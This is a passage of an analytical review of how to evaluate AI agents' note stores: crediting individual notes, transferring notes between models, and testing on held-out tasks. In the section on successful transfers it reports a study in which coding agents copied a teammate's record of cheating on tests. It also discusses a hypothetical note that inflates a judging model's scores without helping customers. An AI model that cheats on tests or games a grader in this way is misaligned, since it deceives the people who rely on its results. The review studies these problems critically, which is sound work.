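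Retrieval causes two other problems that a baseline wouldn't fix. First, many benchmarks give each question its own notes. If a question has ten notes and the agent answers it once, that single result can determine at most one of the ten values. Second, some notes always appear together, so the log can determine only their total value. Duplicates are especially likely to appear together because a similarity search tends to find both or neither.

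Behnam checked 14 benchmarks in 55 configurations and found that none of them determined the value of a single note. The check uses only the lists of retrieved notes, so no model had to answer questions. The result is not very surprising given the theorem, because in all 55 configurations, questions that drew on the same notes retrieved the same number of them, and a slightly extended version of the proof covers that case. The benchmarks are still good for their main purpose of comparing the accuracy of whole systems. The finding doesn't cover agents like the one in Anthropic's example, which choose which files to open and so read different numbers of notes on different tickets.

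### Making the log informative

Behnam's method, LEDGER, calculates a value and a confidence interval for each note whose value can be determined from the log, and labels the rest undetermined. It gives notes that always appear together a single shared value. Since retrieval causes the problem, changing retrieval can reduce it. To make future logs more informative, LEDGER randomly chooses whether to retrieve three, five or eight notes. About 40% of the notes retrieved are the least-used among the 20 most similar to the question, and the rest are the most similar ones.

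Varying the number of notes does not by itself separate the notes' values from the baseline. If the agent always takes the most similar notes, the top three for a question are also in its top five and top eight. Raising the value of each of the three by $s/3$ and lowering the baseline by $s$ then leaves every prediction for that question unchanged, at least if the three notes seldom come up for other questions. The less-used notes prevent this because they differ each time the agent sees the question.

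The main test used HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from two encyclopedia articles, with the paragraphs for all questions pooled in one store. With varied sizes but ordinary retrieval, the log determined the value of 0.1% of the notes. With LEDGER's retrieval, it determined 79.7%. The change in retrieval also affected how well the agent answered:

| Benchmark | Evidence found by ordinary retrieval | Change in accuracy with LEDGER (95% interval) |
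|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 93% | −2.6 points (−4.2 to −0.9) |
| LongMemEval | 46% | +0.8 points (−1.9 to +3.8) |
| LoCoMo | 24% | +2.7 points (+1.0 to +4.4) |

On HotpotQA, ordinary retrieval already finds most of the evidence, so a less-used note often takes the place of something the agent needs. Accuracy fell by 6.9 points on the HotpotQA questions where ordinary retrieval had found all the evidence, and didn't measurably change on the others. On LoCoMo, a collection of long conversations, ordinary retrieval misses so much of the evidence that a less-used note is less likely to displace something the agent needs. Choosing notes more randomly from the whole store determined at least 98% of the values on HotpotQA, but lowered accuracy by 13 points or more.

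The 79.7% depends on favourable conditions. The log covers 300 questions with 24 attempts at each, which is more repetition than a support desk would see. On two LoCoMo conversations, with 12 attempts per question, LEDGER determined only 32% of the values, compared with 19% for ordinary retrieval with varied sizes. Pooling can also reduce accuracy. On LongMemEval, moving from a separate store for each question to a shared one lowered it by 15.7 points, though an agent that already keeps all its notes in one store wouldn't see a further drop.

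A value is determined if the log contains enough variation to separate that note from the others, but it can still be wrong. It can reflect the difficulty of the tasks for which the agent retrieves the note, as Memory Worth does. Behnam accepts that the values describe associations unless retrieval is independent of the task, and could check the confidence intervals only on simulated logs with known values.

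Those simulations also suggest that simple averages are somewhat useful. In one with 40 notes, LEDGER reported values for 31, which had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the true values. The simple credit rule, which scores each note by the average reward of the episodes that used it, reached 0.72 across all 40. So a system that credits notes for successful episodes may rank them reasonably well when tasks are similar and the notes appear in varied combinations. But its scores can't show whether a note is worth having at all, and if every episode uses the same number of notes, collecting more episodes won't change that.

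Leaving notes out at random would address both the missing variation and the influence of the task. Each time the agent retrieves a note, the software could drop it with a fixed probability and record that it did. This would vary the number of notes the agent reads. It would also allow a fair comparison between tickets where the agent read the note and tickets where the software dropped it, because a ticket's difficulty can't affect a random choice. If the software drops each note 10% of the time, the manager needs about 540 retrievals of a note to have an 80% chance of detecting that it raises the success rate from 50% to 70%. Dropping it half the time reduces this to about 180 retrievals, but lowers the success rate on tickets where the agent retrieves the note by 10 points during the test instead of 2.

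The drop rate also affects how much credit duplicates receive. At 10%, the other version of note A is nearly always present, so each version appears to add only 0.02, not much more than its leave-one-out estimate. At 50%, each appears to add 0.1, which is its Shapley value.

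## Can a different model use the notes?

A note's utility depends on which model reads it, so the manager's measurements may not hold once the support desk switches to another model. A store of notes can grow for years, and the models that read it change much sooner. Testing a note with a different model also helps show why it works. If a model from another company benefits from note A as much as the original reader did, the benefit can't depend on habits that only the writer and the original reader share.

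### The writer-by-reader grid

The experiment is a grid with one row for each writer and one column for each reader. Every reader attempts the same tasks with each writer's store, and once more with no notes. The stores stay frozen so no reader can add notes.

The easiest reader to set up is the same model in a fresh session. The experimenter clears the old conversation, as in PAST-Bench, and should also clear temporary files and any memory the provider keeps for the account, so that only the store remains.

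Testing the notes with another version of the same model shows how an upgrade would affect their usefulness. In *Spatial Memory Agent* (2026), notes written by a large Qwen3.5 model raised a smaller Qwen3.6 model's accuracy from 54.1% to 63.5% on RoboSpatial, a spatial reasoning benchmark.

A model trained by a different developer probably shares the fewest habits with the model that wrote the notes. *Voice Memory for Agentic Speech Recognition* (2026) tests notes on how to correct the errors of speech-recognition software. On one set of recordings, Claude got 6.68% of words wrong without notes, 6.08% with notes tuned for a MiniMax model, and 3.94% with notes it had developed itself. The MiniMax notes gave about a fifth of the improvement that Claude's own notes did.

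This example shows why each reader needs two comparisons. The score without notes shows whether the inherited notes help at all, and the score with the reader's own notes shows how much it loses by using inherited ones instead. Ideally, both writers take notes on the same past episodes. If each model writes about its own attempts, a difference between the stores could come from better experience as well as better note-taking.

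### How much accuracy survives a swap

In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) had two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, condense the same 48 synthetic histories into free-form notes. Each model then answered 160 questions per history, about facts, changes over time and contradictions, from its own notes and from the other model's. The answers are random codes, so a model can't know them from training and has almost no chance of guessing them.

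To measure what a new reader B keeps when it inherits notes from writer A, they define a ratio called Retained Performance After Swap:

$$\text{RPAS}(A \to B) = \frac{S_{A \to B} - \text{chance}}{S_{B \to B} - \text{chance}}.$$

Here $S_{A \to B}$ is B's accuracy with A's notes, and $S_{B \to B}$ is its accuracy with its own. A ratio of 1 means that the swap costs nothing, and a ratio above 1 means that the inherited notes are better than B's own. The table gives the accuracies, along with those for two other ways of keeping the history:

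| What the reader has | Llama reads | Qwen reads |
|---|---|---|
| Notes written by Llama | 37.6% | 33.9% |
| Notes written by Qwen | 47.5% | 47.2% |
| Fixed-format records made by Llama | 84.6% | 98.8% |
| Fixed-format records made by Qwen | 84.5% | 98.8% |
| The full history | 71.2% | 91.1% |

Qwen's accuracy is 33.9% with Llama's notes and 47.2% with its own, a ratio of about 0.72 and a loss of 13.28 points. Llama's accuracy is 47.5% with Qwen's notes and 37.6% with its own, a ratio of about 1.26 and a gain of 9.91 points. One of the study's planned tests averaged the two directions and found no loss. That average hides Qwen's loss, so anyone planning an upgrade would do well to test the specific switch they intend to make.

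Goyal and Ray describe free-form notes as strongly coupled to the model that wrote them. The table suggests a simpler explanation, which is that Qwen writes better notes. Both readers did better with them, by 11.6 points on average. If each model wrote in a style that mainly it could follow, models would do better with their own notes even after allowing for the quality of each writer. That advantage is

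$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(S_{L \to L} + S_{Q \to Q}) - (S_{L \to Q} + S_{Q \to L})\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(37.6 + 47.2 - 33.9 - 47.5) = 1.7 \text{ points},$$

which is small beside the difference between the writers.

Other grids of writers and readers gave similar results. *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (2026) combined three writers with four readers on questions about long conversations, and notes written by GPT-5.6 Luna gave the highest accuracy with most readers. Yang and colleagues also crossed two writers with two readers and ruled out an advantage of more than 0.038 for notes from the reader's own model family, although those notes gave almost no benefit that could be lost.

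### What the writer left out

Goyal and Ray repeated the questions with better evidence to find out where the notes failed. Averaged over all four combinations of writer and reader, accuracy was 41.6% with the notes as usual, 45.2% when the reader got the exact notes relevant to the question, and 91.9% when it got the original events. The difference between the last two figures, 46.7 points, is the loss from writing. That is 80% of the 58.4 points that separate the notes as usual from perfect accuracy. Those 58.4 points include errors models made when reading their own notes, so the result doesn't mean that writing caused 80% of the loss from swapping models.

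In a preliminary check with a larger size limit, Qwen's notes kept 85.6% of the evidence the questions required and Llama's kept 64.5%. Accuracy in the main experiment was much lower than these shares. Some questions need several facts at once, and some of the evidence may have survived in a form the readers couldn't use.

Unfamiliar style doesn't seem to be the problem. When Qwen rewrote Llama's notes in its own style, its accuracy fell by 1.2 points. When Llama rewrote Qwen's notes, accuracy fell by 4.2 points, but this was a poor test because Llama rewrote only 42% of the intended notes and often dropped the exact codes.

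The fixed-format records avoid most of these losses. Each one has a subject, a relation and a value, such as "project A, deadline, Friday", and the model fills in only the value. Swapping the writer changed accuracy by an average of 0.04 points. But the researchers built the format from the same fields they used to generate the histories, so it had a place for everything the questions could cover. The readers also searched these records differently from the notes. At the support desk, the page limit in note A would fit easily into a record, but there would be no field for a lesson that nobody had anticipated.

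Rewriting the old notes can't recover facts they left out, and it never brought the new model to 90% of the accuracy it had with its own notes. Rewriting from the full history reached that level in 34 of 48 cases when Qwen did the rewriting, at a typical cost of about $0.76. It never worked with Llama, which hit its output limit before finishing. The manager would be wise to keep the original ticket logs, where privacy rules allow, at least until the new model has shown it can work from the old notes.

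Poor text can also worsen the performance of every model that reads it. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026), two GPT models repeatedly rewrote instruction files for agents without any feedback on the results. Each model then worked with its own final version and with the other's. All four combinations performed worse than the same models did with the original files, by 6.0 points on average.

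### Notes passed between coding agents

The notes in the previous experiment recorded facts from a history. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Transfer Learning*, tested general lessons for programming, such as writing a small test before submitting a change. Three models wrote lessons from their own attempts, and the researchers gave each reader lessons from benchmarks other than the one it was working on. The table shows average success rates on three coding benchmarks:

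| Reader | No notes | Another model's notes | Own notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 51.5% | 51.8% (DeepSeek V3.2), 52.8% (Qwen3-Coder) | 54.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 48.6% | 50.1% (GPT-5-mini) | 51.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 40.2% | 41.3% (GPT-5-mini) | 41.3% |

Models did better with inherited notes than with no notes in all four pairings, by 0.3 to 1.5 points. This was also true when GPT-5-mini, the strongest of the three models, inherited notes from the weaker ones. Two models did best with their own notes, while Qwen3-Coder did equally well with its own notes and inherited ones.

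The retained-performance ratio would be misleading here. GPT-5-mini's accuracy with DeepSeek's notes is 95% of its accuracy with its own, which sounds like a successful transfer. But it already solves half the tasks without any notes. A better measure for ordinary work subtracts the score without notes, $S_{\varnothing \to B}$, instead of chance:

$$\text{retained gain} = \frac{S_{A \to B} - S_{\varnothing \to B}}{S_{B \to B} - S_{\varnothing \to B}}.$$

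For GPT-5-mini with DeepSeek's notes, this gives 0.3/2.8, or about 11%. The two measures agree in the study of random codes because a reader without notes scores close to zero there.

But dividing by a small gain makes the result very unstable. Goyal and Ray use their ratio only when the reader's own notes bring its score to at least 20 points above chance, and none of the gains from coding notes comes close to that. With at most 100 tasks per benchmark, the improvements from inherited notes amount to a few tasks at most, and some scores on individual benchmarks were lower than without notes. The consistent direction is mildly encouraging, but it should be tested on many more tasks before anyone relies on it.

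Kim and colleagues suggest that notes carry some bias from the model that wrote them. The formula for the own-notes advantage gives 1.75 points for GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek, and 0.75 for GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-Coder. Writing style may not explain all of this advantage, since each model took notes on its own attempts and may have recorded warnings about mistakes it is especially likely to repeat.

### Reading a store built by another agent

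In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested transfer on customer service for a simulated bank, which is similar to the invented support desk. The agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up rules in about 700 policy documents and updates a database. A program scores 96 of the 97 tasks by checking the final state of the database, so flattering a judging model wouldn't help on those tasks.

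Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5 each built a store of notes by attempting every task four times. After a failed attempt, the software showed the model the correct sequence of actions, and the model wrote a rule stating what to do when a customer behaves in a certain way. The researchers then froze both stores and let each model search the other's.

| Reader | No notes | Other model's frozen store | Own store, fourth attempt |
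|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 28.9% | 23.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | 31.4% | 49.5% |

Mistral gained 22.4 points from Sonnet's store (95% interval 16.0 to 28.9), and Sonnet gained 6.6 from Mistral's (1.8 to 11.9). The paper also compares Mistral's 28.9% using Sonnet's store with its average of 17.0% using its own, but that average includes the first attempts, when the store held nothing about the current task. On the fourth attempt, which is a fairer comparison, Sonnet's notes were better than Mistral's for both models, much as Qwen's were in the smaller study.

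The researchers also looked at tasks that the reader had never solved in four attempts without notes but that the writer had solved at least once while building its store. Notes had the clearest opportunity to help on these tasks. Mistral had 49 of them and succeeded in 31% of its attempts with Sonnet's store (interval 22% to 41%). Sonnet had only seven and succeeded in 9 of 28 attempts, or 32% (interval 5% to 63%).

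Seven tasks are too few to establish that notes transfer equally well in both directions, even though the percentages are similar. Four of Sonnet's nine successes came from a single task, and three of the seven tasks produced none. Selecting tasks that the reader had never solved also exaggerates the benefit. A reader that solves a task 20% of the time has about a 41% chance of failing four times in a row, and may then succeed on a later attempt without any help. Sonnet also succeeded in 14 of 200 attempts (7%) at the other 50 tasks it had never solved alone, on which Mistral had never succeeded with its own notes. This is roughly the success rate that can come from luck or from notes that had not yet led to a success.

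A more important limitation is that the researchers tested the stores on the tasks used to build them. The writer's instructions were to copy the correct actions word for word, and the software rejected rules that left out important values. The stores are therefore more like C than A. Tablan and colleagues, who work for the company that makes the memory system, reasonably reply that the simulated customer behaves differently each time, so the reader still has to recognise when a rule applies. They also argue, less convincingly, that successful transfer is evidence against stored answers, but a second model can read an answer as easily as the first.

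### When a transfer fails

If note A helps the support desk's current model but not a new one, the note may still contain true and useful knowledge.

The writer may have used private shorthand. *MemCollab* (2026) argues that a record of one model's reasoning mixes the structure of the task with that model's stylistic preferences and shortcuts. A version of note A that read "ord-srch: pg till null" might help its writer but not another model. The manager can check by restating the note in plain words, without adding any information, and running the new model again. If the note now helps, the wording was the problem. *Rosetta Memory* (2026) automates this translation with two trained models, one that adjusts how each writer's experience enters the store and one that rewrites the store for each reader.

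The new model may simply be a weaker reader. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) gave two readers the same stored memories from six memory systems. When Qwen3-32B replaced a Gemini model, one score stayed the same and the other five fell, in one case from 88.4 to 72.8. The ranking of the systems hardly changed (rank correlation 0.94), so the stored memories still differed in quality even though the second reader used them less well. At the support desk, a weak model might understand note A and still lose track after the second page of orders. Plain wording wouldn't help, and the model would probably also struggle with notes from other writers.

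Or the new model may not need the note. If it already fetches every page of results, it will handle long order histories well with or without note A, and the note's utility will be zero. Its score without notes is enough to show this. The same thing limited Sonnet's gain at the simulated bank. Without notes, Sonnet could already solve, at least some of the time, 25 of the 32 tasks that Mistral had solved while building its store. Models' needs can also differ by type of task. In *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?*, DeepSeek V4 Flash did better than two other readers at combining several recorded facts, while Qwen 3.8 Flash was best at drawing inferences from a conversation.

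### When a transfer succeeds

A successful transfer shows that the notes contain something another model can use. That may be knowledge about how to do the work, but it could also be an old answer or a tip about the scorer.

*MemRL* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the largest transfers. Gemini 3 Pro built a store by working ten times through the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Three other models then took the test with access to the frozen store. Qwen3-235B rose from 15.0% to 53.1%, Gemini 3 Flash from 34.7% to 58.3% and GPT-5.2 from 35.4% to 57.1%. The paper attributes these gains to problem-solving patterns that any model can use. But it explains Gemini 3 Pro's own gain by saying that the questions have little in common and the agent memorised solutions to particular ones. The other models faced the same questions, so they were probably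 reading those solutions too.

Advice on exploiting a grader can also pass from one model to another. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found that coding agents with access to a teammate's record of cheating on tests cheated in 0% to 61% of their own submissions, depending on the models involved.

Note B would pass a transfer test easily. Almost any model can open a report with a table, and the same judging model would grade the result. With some invented figures, the manager's grid might look like this:

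| Change in tickets marked complete | Current model | Stronger model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note A, on long order histories | +40 points | 0 | +5 points |
| Note B, on all tickets | +10 points | +10 points | +10 points |

Note B looks the more dependable of the two, although it may not help customers at all. Adding more readers to the grid wouldn't correct this impression, because the same scorer grades every cell.

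## Do the notes help on tasks the writer never saw?

When another model is given the notes, the tasks may stay the same, so the notes may help only because they contain answers to those tasks. To test whether the notes contain transferable knowledge, an experimenter also has to change the tasks. The meaning of any gain then depends on how much the new tasks differ from the old ones.

### Four distances

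| Distance | Example at the support desk | What a gain shows |
|---|---|---|
| The same task again | Ticket 4417 comes back | The store kept something useful about this task, perhaps only the answer |
| A new task in the same environment | Another customer has a long order history | The notes describe the tools, rules or typical mistakes of this workplace |
| A new environment | A different shop uses different order software | The notes contain a method that doesn't depend on one system |
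| A new domain | The agent does bookkeeping or programming | The notes contain general working habits |

Note C can help only when ticket 4417 comes back. Note A helps with new tickets at the same desk, and would help at another shop only if that shop's software also cuts off search results. Note D might help anywhere. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes repeated tasks, unseen variants and distinct tasks, because copying the most similar old episode can otherwise be mistaken for learning.

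The task and the environment can also change separately. *LifeMem* (2026) moves an agent from answering questions with Wikipedia to checking claims with it, and from customer service at a shop to customer service at an airline. Raw logs of past work did not help with the move to the airline because too many details differed, but more general skills did.

Experience from a related task doesn't always help. *MC-EvoBench* (2026) gives agents in the game Minecraft stored experience from a related task, from an unrelated one, or in shuffled form, and compares each with no experience. Agents succeeded at making stone tools 5% of the time with related experience and 15% of the time with none. The comparison uses only five matched seeds, so the drop could be due to chance, but there is no sign of a benefit.

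### When the same task comes back

*Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) bases its main results on new attempts at the tasks the notes came from, and reports a separate experiment on held-out tasks. A test on repeated tasks rewards notes like C at least as much as notes like A.

Changing a task just enough to make the old answer wrong can reveal when an agent is reusing a stored answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Inference-Time Overreliance Using Agentic Memory* (2026) builds pairs of questions that share most of their content with a stored exchange. The stored answer is right for one question and wrong for the other. At the support desk, the manager could resend ticket 4417 in two versions, one unchanged and one in which the refund went to the customer's new card. An agent that blames the old card both times is repeating note C without checking the order database.

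### Keeping near-duplicates out of the test

Removing the original tasks from the test isn't enough if close copies remain. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems*, give an example from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. If an agent is tested on the first AI Mathematical Olympiad prize competition, excluding that competition by name still leaves the second one in the store. The second builds on the first, and one of its gold-medal solutions reuses code from the first competition's winner.

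They address this by holding out 12 competitions, one from each of 12 fields, and building notes only from 148 others that the 12 could not have influenced. With these notes, an agent's average normalised score on the held-out competitions more than doubled (+123.9%). The gain is large, but the notes condense winning solutions by people, so it shows how much good notes can help rather than what an agent learns from its own attempts.

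Similarity checks can catch other copies. *FocusMem* (2026), a paper on agents that operate graphical interfaces, hides any past episode that has the same identifier, annotated instance or instruction template as the current task. A template is the instruction with its variable parts blanked out, so "Refund order 4417" and "Refund order 5120" would match. At a support desk, this strict rule might also remove the ordinary new tickets the notes are supposed to help with.

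*M$^\star$* (2026) compares the words in each pair of items instead, dividing the number of content words they share by the number that appear in either. The closest match between the stored episodes, the validation set and the test set scored 0.37, where 1 would mean identical vocabulary. But word overlap can miss a duplicate, since "Where is my refund for the headphones?" and "You still owe me money" could concern the same payment.

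For the support desk, the safest split is by time and by incident. The manager would build the store from tickets through September, test it on October's, and leave out any October ticket that continues an earlier case. Tickets used to choose between two versions of a note also have to stay out of the final test, because the chosen version may have done better because it happened to suit those tickets.

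### How much of a gain carries over?

Piao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?*, measured the loss between practice and test. They studied skills, which are instruction files that an agent loads before each task. Six methods wrote a skill for each of six benchmarks, using the same model, agent and split. With each gain measured against the agent without a skill,

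$$\text{retention} = \text{gain on test tasks} - \text{gain on training tasks}.$$

Of the 36 skills, 21 improved results on their training tasks. Five of those kept the whole gain on new tasks of the same kind, 13 kept part of it and three kept none. Some loss would be expected even if the advice were good, because picking the skills that did well in training favours lucky ones. But the wording of some skills suggests that they also contain rules that suit only the training tasks. In one run, an edit replaced "create a summary file when one is required" with a rule to create one for every task. The success rate rose by 5 points on the training tasks and fell by 5 on the test tasks. An earlier edit in the same run added general checks of the output, which raised the training score by 2.5 points and the test score by 10.

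### Four measures for a growing store

A split into training and test tasks gives one result at the end. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is One Score Enough?*, propose a framework called SeqMem-Eval that also follows the store while it grows. Let $x_\tau$ be the task at step $\tau$ of a stream of $T$ tasks, $M_\tau$ the store when that task arrives, and $s(x, M)$ equal to 1 if the agent solves task $x$ with store $M$ and 0 if it fails. The four main measures are averages of the following quantities:

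| Measure | Quantity averaged | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Online utility | $s(x_\tau, M_\tau)$ | Success on each task as it arrives |
| Held-out generalization | $s(x, M_T)$ for held-out $x$ | Success on unseen tasks with the final store |
| Backward transfer | $s(x_\tau, M_{\tau+t}) - s(x_\tau, M_\tau)$ | Change on an old task after $t$ more updates |
| Forgetting | $\max_{\tau \le \tau' \le \tau+t} s(x_\tau, M_{\tau'}) - s(x_\tau, M_{\tau+t})$ | Loss from the best earlier result on an old task |

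Many papers report only online utility, which can be misleading. On APIBench, where a model has to write the right call to a software library, Dong and colleagues obtained these results with Qwen3-8B:

| Method | Success on the stream | Success on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No notes | 64.5% | 67.8% |
| AWM | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| ExpeL, one attempt per task | 70.6% | 66.7% |
| ExpeL, up to three attempts | 82.0% | 73.3% |
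| G-Memory | 80.8% | 67.5% |

G-Memory, which organises past experience as a graph, gained 16.3 points on the stream and lost 0.3 on held-out tasks. A test with 120 held-out tasks could miss a gain of several points, but it would probably have detected a gain of 16. Tasks in the stream may resemble one another more than they resemble the held-out tasks, though the paper doesn't test this. ExpeL, which draws lessons from successes and failures, did best on both, but much of its lead on the stream probably comes from retries.

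The results were weaker when the agent used notes on tasks less like the ones they came from. Notes from a set of mathematics problems gave small and inconsistent gains on problems from AIME, a harder mathematics contest. On physics questions, the agent did worse with the mathematics notes than without notes.

Backward transfer retests tasks the writer has already seen, so a stored answer would raise it. But when a task was retested right after the store was updated with it, results often improved by less than 5 points and sometimes got worse. Many of these methods apparently didn't save a usable answer.

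Measured forgetting also rises by chance as the number of checks grows. Suppose the store never changes and the agent has a 50% chance of solving a task on each attempt. With two checks, the best result averages 0.75 and the last one 0.5, so measured forgetting averages 0.25. With five checks, it averages 0.47. Dong and colleagues found that forgetting generally grew over longer horizons, and some of that growth would presumably have appeared with a frozen store. A control run with a frozen store would show how much.

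### Sixteen failures and 86 new tasks

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses*, ran one of the more careful held-out tests. Their system, Recuris, handles customer service for a simulated online shop, and a program checks whether the database ends in the right state. Before any run, they divided the shop's 114 tasks into 16 for collecting failures to learn from, 12 for screening changes, and 86 for the final test. A separate agent reads the logs of failures on those 16 tasks and revises the store.

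This store contains more than notes. Besides skills for particular actions, it specifies how to track unfinished goals, when to show a skill, and how to verify that an action succeeded. The agent solved 54.1% of the held-out tasks with an initial store that held no lessons. Three runs of the revision process produced nine later versions, eight of which raised the success rate by 9.0 to 17.4 points, with 95% intervals that exclude zero.

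The top of that range is probably optimistic because it comes from the best of nine versions, and the final version from the same run gained only 9.3 points. The versions also share the same 16 failures and test tasks, so they don't confirm the gain independently. A gain of about ten points is a fairer summary, and is still substantial for tasks that weren't used to build the store.

Yu and colleagues also counted how often the software used the store. In five of the six later versions with a count, it used the store on between 78 and 86 of the 86 tasks. In the sixth, a broken connection kept the software from using the store on any task, and this was the only one of the nine versions without a clear gain (+3.8 points, interval −2.3 to +9.9). Without the count, it would have looked as if the store's lessons had stopped working.

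The paper concludes that the gain isn't a generic prompting effect. The count is good evidence that delivery matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the skills' content. When the agent is about to change the database, the software holds the action back, shows the relevant skill and lets the agent try again, so the pause itself might help. A placebo skill shown at the same moment would test this.

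Other results in the paper suggest that the skills contributed little of the gain. On all 114 tasks, the agent succeeded 58.1% of the time with neither part of the memory, 82.0% when it tracked unfinished goals but had no skills, and 83.6% with both. The skills added 1.5 points, with an interval from −2.4 to +5.7. Removing various skills from another version changed its held-out result by no more than 2.3 points in either direction. The improvement that carried over to new customers seems to have come mostly from better tracking of unfinished goals.

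On airline tasks, two runs showed no clear effect. The agent already solved 73% and 81% of the held-out tasks, and the software invoked the store on only 15 of 25 and 13 of 29 of them. Yu and colleagues explain that the failures worth repairing had gone into the training and screening sets, leaving little to fix in the test. The test was also small. Two runs of an identical store on the 86 shop tasks gave an interval of about ±7 points, which would widen to about ±13 with 25 tasks, so a true gain of ten points could easily go undetected.

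### Notes from other kinds of programming

In the shop experiment, the old and new tasks shared the same tools and policies. The programming lessons that Kim and colleagues tested always came from other benchmarks, which is a bigger change. Their main experiment covers six benchmarks, from short programming puzzles to repairs of large projects and machine-learning research. A task counts as solved if any of three attempts succeeds. The table shows results for GPT-5-mini, with task counts that follow from the scores on each benchmark:

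| What the agent reads | Success rate | Tasks solved, of about 491 |
|---|---|---|
| No notes | 52.3% | 257 |
| Raw traces of commands and results | 53.4% | 262 |
| Extracted workflows | 53.8% | 264 |
| Summaries with an analysis of the outcome | 54.6% | 268 |
| General insights | 56.0% | 275 |

Insights raised the score by 3.7 points, a net gain of 18 tasks. The largest gain on a single benchmark, 8.3 points in machine-learning research, appears to be one task out of twelve. Still, insights also helped two other models, by 2.6 and 1.8 points, which makes it less likely that the gains are due to luck alone.

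More general notes did better, although full copies beat summaries when the task was to recall a fact from a page. A raw trace contains file names, commands and library versions that may be wrong elsewhere. In one of the paper's cases, the agent followed a trace from a house-price task and ran into an error. To check that generality matters and not just the format, Kim and colleagues asked a model to guess the original task from each insight. When the task was hard to guess, the insights led to a success rate 1.1 points higher than when it was easy to guess, a small difference in the expected direction.

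To find out what transferred, the researchers had GPT-5 classify the cases where the agent failed without notes and succeeded with insights. Most of the benefit fell under what they call meta-knowledge, such as inspecting the code before editing it, keeping changes small, following the required output format and writing a quick test. Only 5.5% involved an algorithmic strategy. This classification, like other verdicts based on logs, may include successes that had nothing to do with the notes.

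If the classification is roughly right, much of what transfers between benchmarks resembles note D, since a developer could have written "inspect, edit, test, submit" before the agent had attempted any tasks. A page of standard programming advice would therefore be a better baseline than no notes.

All six benchmarks also involve programming, and Kim and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to shared languages and command lines. Of the four distances, this transfer is closer to a new environment than to a new domain.

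### Losses on tasks the agent can't yet solve

An average gain can hide losses on particular tasks. Hu, Long and Wang (2026), in *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory*, studied the text game of household chores. An agent stored experience from 200 tasks of the form "put X in Y", then from 200 of the form "put a clean X in Y". They tested it on 100 held-out cleaning tasks and compared it with an agent that had practised only cleaning tasks. They also divided the test tasks by whether the agent had solved them without any memory, which it did for 54.

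| Form of the notes | Practised cleaning tasks only | Practised both kinds | Change on the 54 easy tasks | Change on the 46 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw traces | 80.5% | 71.0% | +4.6 points | −26.1 points |
| Insights | 65.5% | 72.0% | +9.3 points | +3.3 points |

With raw traces, the extra experience lowered the overall success rate by 9.5 points, and the whole loss came from the hard tasks. This is probably because the agent retrieved only one stored item per task. A trace of carrying a bowl to the fridge looks relevant to a task about a clean bowl, but it leaves out the washing and takes the place of a trace that includes it.

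In Hu and colleagues' result, "negative transfer" means that the agent did worse with both sets of traces than with only the cleaning notes. It still did 17 points better than it did without memory. The result is therefore not directly comparable with Kim and colleagues' failures, which are tasks the agent solved without notes and failed with them. By that definition, a task the agent already fails without notes can't get worse.

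The table also supports insights less strongly than the changes alone suggest. Insights gained 6.5 points and traces lost 9.5, but their final success rates were almost equal. Insights had more room to gain because they were much less useful when the agent had practised only cleaning. However, insights were clearly ahead in BabyAI, a game set in a grid of rooms, with 55.0% against 46.0%.

Hard tasks can also gain the most. When the BabyAI agent practised the harder kind of task before facing the easier kind, raw traces from that practice raised its success by 7.0 points overall and by 16.7 on the tasks it couldn't solve alone. Notes therefore seem to matter most on hard tasks, whether they help or hurt. The evidence comes from only one pair of tasks in each game and two runs per condition, but once the manager has a run without notes, separating the tasks the agent could solve alone from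 those it couldn't needs no extra runs.

### Separating the notes from the system around them

Whether notes help in a new environment also depends on which environment it is. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026), memory from each of three other environments raised success on the software repairs in SWE-bench, while memory from other environments lowered success on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps. The experiment doesn't show which parts of the memory caused either effect.

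An agent with a memory system may do well in a new domain because its old notes help, because the system is good at taking new notes, or because its way of searching suits any subject. *Memory Transplants for LLM Agents* separates these explanations with a two-by-two design that varies the stored content and the storage mechanism independently. In the support desk example, one could move the notes into another agent's memory system, or move the memory system without its notes.

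The study moved five memory systems from programming to mathematics. When the agent could read the store but not change it, the transferred content gave limited benefit over no memory. The mechanisms helped in some systems and not in others. Gains reached 15 points for the weaker of two small models and 7 for the stronger one, but these are maximums over many conditions, so they are a poor guide to the gain from a typical transfer. The limited benefit from content is still a good reason to freeze the store when testing whether old notes help in a new domain, because a gain may otherwise come from notes the agent adds during the test.

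### Does a note have to work far from home?

A support-desk manager could fairly object to much of this. The manager's agent will never do mathematics, so it doesn't matter whether note A would help with it. Note A can be the most valuable note the agent has even if it fails at every other shop. The right test uses the tasks the agent will actually get, in the proportions it will get them.

A note that helps only on tasks like those it came from can still be worth keeping, although its failure on other tasks limits what one can claim about general learning. *Which Memory Operation Drives Recovery?* reports that memory raised accuracy on programming tasks from 39% to between 54% and 61%. After a switch to mathematics, agents with and without memory soon performed about the same, because the model's own ability mattered most.

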